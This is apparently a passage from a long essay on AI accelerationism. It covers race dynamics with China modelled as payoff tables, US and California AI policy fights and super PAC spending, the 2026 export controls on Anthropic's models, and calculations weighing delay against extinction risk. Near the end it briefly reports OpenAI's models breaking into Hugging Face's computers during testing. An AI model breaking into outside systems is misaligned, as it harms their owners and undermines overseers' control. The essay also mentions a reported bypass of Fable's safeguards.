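4. Slowing down is therefore dangerous.

Somebody will probably build powerful AI eventually, but how soon depends partly on the choices of governments and companies. Training a frontier model takes advanced chips, nearly all of which come from factories in Taiwan, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek still released a strong open-weight model, R1, in January 2025, which Marc Andreessen called "AI's Sputnik moment". Once one lab has released a model, others know what is possible and can study its answers, so an American lab that moves faster may also speed up its rivals.

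Whether a lead is decisive depends on its size. In June 2026 a group of nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts put Chinese open-weight models "only months behind" the best American ones. A few months' lead is worth a lot of money but would not normally decide a war. It could become decisive if AI began to improve itself. Suppose the leader's AI is twice as capable as the follower's and both double every six months. If the leader then automates its research and doubles every month, after six months its AI is 64 times as capable as the follower's. But hurry would also be most dangerous then, because a lab moving that fast would have very little time to check that each new system still did what people intended.

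People have good reason to fear Chinese dominance, since China's government censors its citizens and has detained huge numbers of people in Xinjiang. But the argument that a rival would use AI worse holds only if the winner can control what it has built. A superintelligence that ignored its makers would be no better if it were American rather than Chinese.

### Two payoff tables

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that slowing down alone is dangerous. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or slow down, and each outcome is scored on a scale where 0 is catastrophe. If both slow down, each scores 6, because they get most of AI's benefits later and more safely. If both race, each scores 3. If only one races, it takes the lead and scores 8, while the other scores 1.

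| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| United States races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Whatever China does, the United States scores 2 more by racing, and the same is true for China. So both race and score 3, although both would have scored 6 if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose both sides admit inspectors, who catch a secret racer early 80% of the time. When that happens, the other side starts racing too, and both score 3. The other 20% of the time, the cheat gets away with it and scores 8, while the side that kept its word scores 1. The cheat's expected score is therefore 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4, and the other side's is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6.

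| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | 6, 6 | 2.6, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 2.6 | 3, 3 |

Cheating now scores less than restraint when the other side is keeping the agreement, so neither side has a reason to break it first. Each side should still race if it expects the other to, so some trust is necessary. With these numbers, the United States should slow down if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that China will, whereas in the first table it should race however likely China is to slow down.

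Which table is closer to reality depends mainly on three things. The first is how reliably inspectors can catch cheating. In this example they must catch it more than 40% of the time, but they would need to catch it 82% of the time if a secret victory were worth 20 instead of 8. The second is how much a secret victory is worth, which depends on how fast AI can improve itself. The third is the risk of losing control. The score of 8 assumes a safe victory. If a hurried winner had more than a one in four chance of causing a catastrophe, racing against a restrained rival would score less than 6 even without inspectors.

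Inspectors would have some advantages, because the largest training runs need data centres that use as much electricity as a town, and only a few factories make the chips. But a building full of chips looks the same from a satellite whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, and a lab that finds a more efficient method can hide a smaller run. Arms control offers precedents for both tables. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's bases, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

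Bessent's remark assumes the first table. Even if he is right that China would not stop while America raced, it might act differently under an agreement with inspections. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) notes that China imposes restrictions on its major AI companies, generally before they release a model. Those rules mostly concern political content, so they are weak evidence that China would accept limits on capability, but they show that its government will hamper its own companies for reasons it considers important.

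### California's SB 1047

Accelerationists used the argument mostly against rules much milder than a pause. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. In its final form the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

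Andreessen's firm a16z, Y Combinator, Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Some opponents warned founders that they could go to prison, though the clause they cited covered people who lied to the state about their safety plans, and legislators later removed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill could slow progress and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules, partly because national security was involved. Elon Musk supported the bill. After winning some changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

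The argument about rivalry with China has little force against SB 1047, which did not require companies to get permission to release models or to train them more slowly. The major labs had also promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own safety plans. The opponents' best argument concerned open-weight models. A company can't withdraw such a model after releasing it, so one worried about lawsuits might stop releasing them, and Chinese models could take their place.

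More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, which put those still working at OpenAI, Google and Meta at odds with their employers. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Sam Altman had called for regulation but now opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His objection, which did not concern China, was that the bill singled out models by their cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive job could be just as dangerous.

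### Investors in the White House and the fight over state laws

Several technology investors took government jobs after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. David Sacks, who co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures, became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, often called its "AI czar". Sriram Krishnan left a16z to advise on AI policy. Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring labs to report their safety tests to the government. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

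With few federal rules left to fight, opponents of regulation in the industry concentrated on the states and sought federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. After another attempt failed that autumn, Trump signed an order in December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though only Congress can pre-empt those laws in general. Opposition came from both parties, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, suggested that pre-emption was "bad policy", according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

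There is a good case for one national rule, since a model released in San Francisco is immediately available in every state, and fifty sets of requirements would be a nuisance. But the House had not proposed a national rule to replace the state ones. The race with China could justify replacing fifty rules with one, or perhaps with none. Anyone who uses it to justify having none, though, also has to show that the state rules would make the United States lose its lead, and requiring companies to publish a safety plan would not do that.

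### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

In 2023 Andreessen had accused large labs of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules, or the officials who enforce them, to its own benefit. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay comparing AI to a mysterious creature that people were pretending was a pile of clothes on a chair. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

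Anthropic had certainly lobbied. The month before, it had endorsed SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047. Newsom then signed SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But most of its duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it would have little effect on a typical start-up, as Dario Amodei pointed out in reply.

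A rule can still favour big companies because they can more easily afford to comply. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.2% of revenue from a lab that earns $5 billion and 2% from one that earns $500 million. That advantage is real but small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars the smaller lab would need to train a competitive model. The accusation would be much stronger against a licensing system, in which officials decide who may release a model and established companies know the officials. Sacks could reasonably worry that mild rules would lead to such a system.

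Anthropic could believe its warnings and also benefit from them, and Sacks came from a firm that had invested in AI, so neither side's motives show whether the rules were good.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025 a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million in announced backing. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The network's stated mission is to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority", hold back innovation or make AI's benefits harder to spread, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

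The founders copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of supporting friendly candidates from both parties and spending heavily against a few opponents, so that other politicians fear being next. Fortune (2025) reported that they hoped to match Fairshake, a super PAC that helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of cryptocurrency, in 2024. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffat, also worked for Fairshake.

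Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. By August 2026 the network had grown to $140 million, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Its main opponent is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and also runs super PACs for both parties. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Amodei gave $1 million to its super PACs. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections. This condition may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit could still spend its other money on elections.

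Both sides spent heavily on the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law imposing safety and reporting duties on the largest AI developers. Groups that favour safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could count this as a win, but Lasher was also likely to support AI rules. Politicians who feared being targeted could also see that the attack on Bores drew more than twice as much spending in his favour as the super PAC spent against him.

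By late June, groups favouring safety had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, while groups favouring fast innovation, including Leading the Future, had spent $22 million, Fortune (2026) reported. Researchers who collected more than 175 of the groups' advertisements found that most did not discuss AI as an issue, so voters could elect or reject a candidate without hearing the argument about China.

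### The November results

After New York, the AI super PACs pulled back from contested races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where a win doesn't show that the spending worked. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

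*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of twelve competitive races. Most of that money came from cryptocurrency companies, and the tally also includes groups that want more AI regulation, one of which backed a losing Republican in Alabama. Democrats won control of Congress, so many of the losing Republicans would probably have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. The results show that the money could not overcome a bad year for Republicans, but not that the argument about China repelled voters. Sherrod Brown won in Ohio despite more than $64 million of cryptocurrency spending against him, which must make the method that Leading the Future copied look less frightening.

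Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, though OpenAI's president had supplied much of it.

### OpenAI's staff and their president's money

Staff had objected to the lobbying before. In August 2025 OpenAI sent a subpoena to a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that was campaigning for SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind some of its critics. When the lawyer revealed this in October, Joshua Achiam, who led the company's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

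Brockman's donations caused a longer dispute. At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the super PAC Leading the Future. On 1 June OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that Brockman had given the money in a personal capacity and that no outside group spoke for the company. The alignment researcher Jason Wolfe welcomed the statement but added that he disliked a lot of what he had heard about the super PAC.

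The statement was incomplete. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the head of Build American AI, the network's advocacy arm, called OpenAI one of his project's four funders and said that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money, but Lehane had advised on setting up the network. After OpenAI's leaders began to warn of catastrophe, Bores complained more broadly about the company's lobbying, pointing to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits.

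Seven OpenAI employees then gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to oppose their president's. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of it. He said four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. The donations are weak evidence of what most staff thought, because seven people are a tiny part of the company and one of them gave nearly all the money. But they are unusually strong evidence of those seven people's views, because they were public, expensive and opposed a man who helps run the company.

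The pressure seems to have had some effect. In June Brockman told staff that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" and that he had no plans to give more, although Leading the Future had promised $50 million from the couple. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance credited his decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability had disappointed employees, and in the same period the company withdrew that support and endorsed a stricter bill. Build American AI, which had joined Leading the Future in a $10 million campaign for pre-emption the year before, also endorsed the stricter bill. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its author.

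### June 2026: the government restricts the labs

The investors' influence in the White House seemed greatest in May 2026. Mythos, which Anthropic had held back in April, had alarmed officials, and Trump was about to sign an order asking labs to let the government examine their strongest models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order. Sacks, who had left his post in March, called Trump to object. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly did the same, though Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

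On 21 May Trump postponed the order, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) concluded that "for now, the accelerationists have won". Semafor reported that the callers had succeeded by appealing to "the accelerationist crowd" among officials, including some in the vice-president's office.

Their victory lasted 12 days, until Trump signed a similar order on 2 June that cut the government's early access from as much as 90 days to 30. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to compel Anthropic without a new law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner,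 even its own employees, access to Mythos or its more heavily protected sibling, Fable. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The reason was a report, apparently from Amazon, of a way to bypass Fable's protections. Anthropic called the gap narrow and said weaker models could do the same things. Lawyers at Lawfare doubted whether using a model remotely counts as an export. On 26 June OpenAI said that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted.

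Sacks supported the action against Anthropic. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) reproduces a post in which he argued that Fable was just Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, people who shouldn't have Mythos would get it. This is a reasonable argument for controlling dangerous models, and supporters of safety rules had made a similar one for years. It is hard to reconcile with his objection, three weeks earlier, to a voluntary review that might have found the fault before release. He might reply that the government should step in only when there is a specific fault, not examine every model in advance, but if a fault is found only after release, customers already have the model.

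Others who wanted less regulation were angry. The entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky wrote that any start-up making frontier models was now "at the mercy of the government". Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Andreessen responded ironically, describing the order, safety and large compliance industry that regulation would bring, but it found no single conclusion in his post. The security experts used the argument about rivalry with China against the White House, writing that with Chinese models only months behind, it was dangerous to take the best American models away from the people who defend computer systems.

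The accelerationists had unintentionally helped to bring this about. They had spent two years defeating or delaying laws that would have set out in advance which models need testing, who tests them and what happens if a model fails. Without such laws, frightened officials used the powers they had. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing system, because it was arbitrary and came after release. Companies cannot prepare for a letter on a Friday evening as they can for a published test.

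The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and the models returned the next day. In August it completed its framework for examining new models but did not publish it. The framework does not apply to open-weight models, so it leaves out the strongest Chinese ones, such as Kimi K3 (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). An official who thought falling behind China was the greatest danger probably would not have designed it that way. But Anthropic's models were unavailable for only 19 days, and a lead of several months can survive many delays of that length.

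## 2024 to 2026: calculating what a delay to AI costs

About three million people died worldwide during the 19 days in June 2026 when Anthropic's strongest models were unavailable, but those models could have saved very few of them. Accelerationists who say that delay kills mean a later AI that could cure most diseases or stop people ageing. In 2023 Marc Andreessen called deaths from delaying it a form of murder, but he did not count them or compare them with the deaths that haste might cause. A first attempt at that comparison needs only two publicly available numbers.

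### The break-even calculation

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. Suppose that getting powerful AI a year sooner would prevent a share *f* of one year's deaths, and that the hurry would raise the risk of human extinction by Δp. Haste then saves *f* × 60 million lives and costs, on average, Δp × 8.2 billion. The two are equal when

Δp = *f* × 60 million / 8.2 billion = *f* × 0.73 percentage points

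If AI would prevent every death (*f* = 1), getting it a year sooner is worth up to 0.73 percentage points of added extinction risk, or about 1 in 140. If it would prevent a tenth of deaths (*f* = 0.1), the limit is 0.073 points, or about 1 in 1,400.

Hanna and Tomas, the two imaginary engineers who disagreed about a one-year pause, can apply the break-even figure to their own estimates. Tomas thought the pause would cut the risk from 10% to 7%. That 3-point cut is about four times the break-even figure of 0.73 points, even if AI would prevent every death (*f* = 1), so he should support the pause. Hanna thought the pause would cut the risk only to 9.9%. Her 0.1-point cut is below 0.73, so she should oppose the pause if *f* is 1. But if *f* is 0.1, the break-even figure is 0.073 points and she should support it.

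A long wait between powerful AI and new treatments does not by itself make *f* small. If cures always arrive ten years after powerful AI, getting the AI a year sooner still brings the cures a year sooner, so they prevent an extra year's worth of deaths. Steps such as building clinics or reforming drug approval lower *f* if an earlier AI would not bring them forward by the same amount. If AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, but getting it a year sooner brought the cures only about two and a half months closer, *f* would be about 0.1. Dario Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade implies that AI would eventually prevent a large share of deaths, but not how much sooner the cures would arrive if AI came a year earlier.

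The calculation also counts every death equally. If AI cured diseases but not ageing, a person it saved might gain 15 years on average, while the average person alive would lose about 40 years in an extinction. Measured in years of life, the break-even figure for *f* = 1 would then fall to about 0.27 points. If AI also stopped ageing, those who died waiting and those who died in a catastrophe would both lose centuries, and the figure would return to about 0.73 points.

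Other omissions also matter. AI might reduce the danger from pandemics or nuclear war, which favours speed. It might also cause disasters that kill millions without ending humanity, or leave survivors under a permanent dictatorship, which favours caution. The largest omission is people who have not yet been born.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to the dangers of AI, estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) how many people could live around the stars in our part of the universe. On his most cautious figures, each second of delay in settling those stars would lose the chance of more than ten trillion human lives, which looks like an overwhelming argument for speed.

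He concluded instead that a person who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety first and care very little about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes only about 1% of the first billion, while extinction wastes all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The conclusion doesn't depend on humanity settling other galaxies. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years on Earth, with 130 million births a year, as now, extinction would prevent 1.3 trillion lives. Avoiding the 60 million deaths from a year's delay would then justify an added extinction risk of only about 1 in 22,000. That limit is 160 times stricter than the one that counts only people alive today.

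Whether to count those 1.3 trillion is an ethical question. On the total view, a good life adds value to the world whether or not the person already exists. On a person-affecting view, an action can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and a person who never exists loses nothing. Any large change in AI policy would also affect who meets whom, and therefore which children are born, so it is hard to identify any future person the change helps or harms.

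Each view has consequences that most people dislike. On the total view, the interests of everyone alive today are almost negligible compared with those of possible descendants. On the simplest person-affecting view, it would be no great loss if everyone became infertile, as long as they lived happily until they died. Many people probably hold a view in between, and would accept a real but limited sacrifice for future generations.

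### Charles Jones weighs wealth against extinction

Andreessen's case for speed rests on economic growth as well as cures. The Stanford economist Charles Jones first tested the value of growth with a rough calculation, and the result surprised him, according to SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) then asked how long a society should keep using a technology that makes everyone richer but might kill them all.

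In the simplest version, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. People can switch it off at any time, keep the gains and face no further risk. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses how many years to run it.

The planner has to compare extra consumption with staying alive. Judging by what Americans will pay for safety, Jones took a year of life to be worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI then brings a gain worth 0.1 of a year's consumption and a 1% chance of losing something worth 6, which costs 0.06. So the planner switches the AI on. But as people get richer, one more purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner stops when

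value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / yearly risk = 10% / 1% = 10

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, often written γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

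| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

At γ = 1 the planner accepts a one in three chance that everyone dies in return for being 55 times as rich. At γ = 2, which many economists consider more realistic, the planner stops using the AI after less than five years. The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's loss is 0.12 and its gain is 0.1, so the planner never switches the AI on at any value of γ.

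Unlimited wealth would not change this result much, because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. On the same numbers, a technology that made everyone infinitely rich tomorrow would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14% if γ is 2 and 8% if γ is 3, assuming incomes would otherwise stay at today's level forever. If incomes would have risen anyway, the limits are lower.

Longer lives change the answer because, in the model, extra years of life do not lose value the way extra purchases do. Suppose 1% of people die each year, AI would halve that rate, and people value each year 1% less than the one before. Halving the death rate makes their remaining lives worth a third more, so they should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%, even if AI makes nobody richer. When Jones allowed AI to lengthen lives in a fuller model, the acceptable risk rose from a few per cent to roughly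 25%. On his figures, cures are a much better reason than growth to take risks, at least for people who are already well off.

The simple model is of limited use for deciding whether to pause because it assumes that the yearly risk never falls, so waiting achieves nothing except delay. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding safety progress during a pause and growth from sources other than AI. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and the new results showed that a pause was the best choice in cases where the original results had not.

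Spending on safety might lower the risk without delaying AI. Jones's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), list a second paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk. American regulators value preventing one death at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of national income per head. A country that acted on this figure would spend far more on AI safety than any country does now. But the spending helps only if researchers know how to use it to make systems safer.

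### Bostrom's surgery

In an early 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately left out future generations and asked when people alive today should want superintelligence for their own sake. He had already written in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people should put more weight on speed, though some readers of the 2026 paper thought he had changed sides. He compared AI to a risky operation on a patient with heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette.

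He assumed that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

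The more useful model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

Here *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, *m* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *n* is the rate afterwards. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not help. These are some of his results:

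| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

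The best delay is longest when research moves at a moderate pace, fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish soon. Bostrom then refined the calculation. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8 months. It rises to 2.6 years if people value each year 3% less than the last, and drops to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. If extra years are worth less to people who already expect many, the best delay is 1.1 years, and launching then carries an 18% risk of killing everyone.

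One simplification makes these delays too short. Bostrom gave everyone the same yearly death rate, which he had to set at 2.5% to get an average of 40 remaining years of life. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. In reality, few young people die in any year and most deaths come decades later, so his model exaggerates how many people would die in the first years of waiting. With the real rate of 0.73%, the same formula gives a delay of nearly 12 years instead of 8 months. The rate would rise as today's population grew older, but even at 1% the formula gives almost nine years.

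This correction affects the simplest version of Bostrom's model, and a large improvement in quality of life would shorten the wait again. Still, the recommendation to launch at once when the risk is about 20% depends heavily on an assumption he made to keep the mathematics simple.

### Hurry first, pause later

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a version of his model in which research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the system and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk at launch starts at 20% and falls by only 5% a year until AGI arrives. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year. The best plan in this scenario is to build AGI immediately, if possible, then pause for 1.3 years before releasing it widely. People would get superintelligence 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise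 have been ready, and the risk at launch would be about 10%, much the same as if they had waited for AGI and then paused.

Bostrom summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An accelerationist can accept the first half, and a supporter of a pause can accept the second. The advice works only if somebody can stop at the right moment. In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) noted that critics could compare this to catching a falling knife. Bostrom wrote that the leading lab is only a few months ahead, less than the 1.3 years his scenario calls for. The lab would need its rivals, and probably China, to stop as well, and they would have to negotiate this when the potential gains were largest.

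The plan also assumes that a finished system is harmless until people release it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers while OpenAI was still testing them. If a much stronger system could do something similar, part of the danger would come during the pause, and building that system sooner would mean facing the danger with less preparation.

Bostrom also listed ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. A government could exempt its armed forces, so that the most secretive users kept working on the most dangerous systems. A temporary ban could become permanent. He wrote that his models do not by themselves support any policy. These risks are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but weaker reasons against pausing at all, because a late pause could go wrong in most of the same ways.

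The acceptable risk also depends on age. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, while someone of about 80 has a chance of around 5%. If AI would prevent every death, the 80-year-old should accept up to 5 percentage points of added extinction risk to get it a year sooner, and the 20-year-old only 0.07. Bostrom noted that the best launch date would probably be earlier if policy gave extra weight to the worst-off, who include many of the old, sick and poor. He thought concern for relatives would roughly cancel out, since old people worry about their grandchildren and young people about their parents.

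### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom answered many of his critics in the discussion under the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the surgery comparison leaves out things people want whatever their own life expectancy, such as for their children to live well and for the world to go on. Bostrom replied that the analysis could inform whoever makes the decision, just as a patient benefits from knowing the odds.

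Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher, calling indifference to everyone who might live later "deeply sociopathic". He pointed out that any earlier generation following the same reasoning would have gambled humanity's existence on a slim chance of living forever. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a complicated ethics, not endorsing it as the whole. He added that governments spend much more on present citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but it shows only that governments give future people less weight, while Habryka's complaint was that the paper gives them none.

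Another commenter programmed Bostrom's formula and asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With an extinction risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the delay before launch grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the extinction risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. A person who cares only a little about the future would surely accept that exchange, so Bostrom's short delays depend on giving future people no weight.

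The same commenter pointed out that the model behind the 97% figure treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to certain death for a randomly chosen 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. The second is arguably better, since the survivors could rebuild, but almost everybody would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that the figure shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he had not called such a risk acceptable.

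The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström also published a reply calling accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 and wrote about his own prospects of reaching 65 without dying in an AI catastrophe. So his objection was partly person-affecting, since he disagreed with Bostrom about the danger to people now alive as well as about future generations.

Others pointed to medicine that does not need superintelligence, such as better treatments for ageing. Bostrom agreed that progress there would justify a longer wait. He wrote that if the death rate fell sharply in the next few years, it might make sense to put off AGI for 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it.

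One participant defended acceleration more strongly than Bostrom had. He argued that a pause would do grave harm to billions of living people, including the readers' own parents, and that supporters of a pause avoid admitting this. He also denied that vast numbers of possible future people outweigh everyone alive. But he conceded that his case depends in large part on the risk being low.

### Which inputs evidence could settle

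Suppose again that AI would prevent every death and that humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years. By the break-even calculation, whether or not people count future generations, they should wait a year if doing so would lower the extinction risk by more than 0.73 percentage points, and hurry if it would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points. Between those figures, the answer depends on whether future generations count.

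The level of risk matters mainly because safety research has more to remove when the risk is high. If a year of research removes a tenth of the risk, these are the lowest risks at which waiting that year is worthwhile:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent (*f*) | Counting people alive now | Also counting the next 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.3% | 0.05% |
| A tenth | 0.7% | 0.005% |

Researchers in the 2022 survey that Vitalik Buterin cited put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10% on average. On that estimate, someone who counts only living people and expects AI to prevent every death is close to the dividing line between waiting and going ahead, while someone who expects it to prevent a tenth of deaths should clearly wait. An accelerationist can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the risk is far below 1% or that waiting hardly reduces it.

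Evidence can settle part of this. Doctors and economists will be able to see whether AI shortens the whole path from an idea to a treatment or only the laboratory work, which will narrow the range for *f*. Labs could also test whether waiting helps by checking whether a year's fixes to one model still work in its successor, which is what Hanna and Tomas disagree about.

The overall risk of extinction is harder to measure because nobody can count how often it happens. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face can shift estimates, but people who start at 1% and at 50% may still disagree widely after seeing the same incident.

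Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that most people did not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that humanity survives, though more did when asked to think about the long-term consequences. Surveys can measure what people think about future generations, but they cannot show which view is right.

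## July to September 2026: lab staff and chief executives call for a slower pace

In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown in AI. Within seven weeks, the heads of four labs had backed a slower pace. Many of these people had spent years making AI more capable and still expected enormous benefits from it, but they now thought a delay could reduce the danger much more than it could have in 2023.

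### Disclosures from April to July

In April Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades in widely used software, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Dario Amodei wrote in June that Mythos proved AI models were "tools of global and national strategic consequence", and that biological risks might soon follow.

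On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on its progress towards automated AI research. Anthropic's model Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI worldwide. The foreign-policy think tank CFR thought the report arguably mattered more than the government's dispute with Anthropic over export controls that month.

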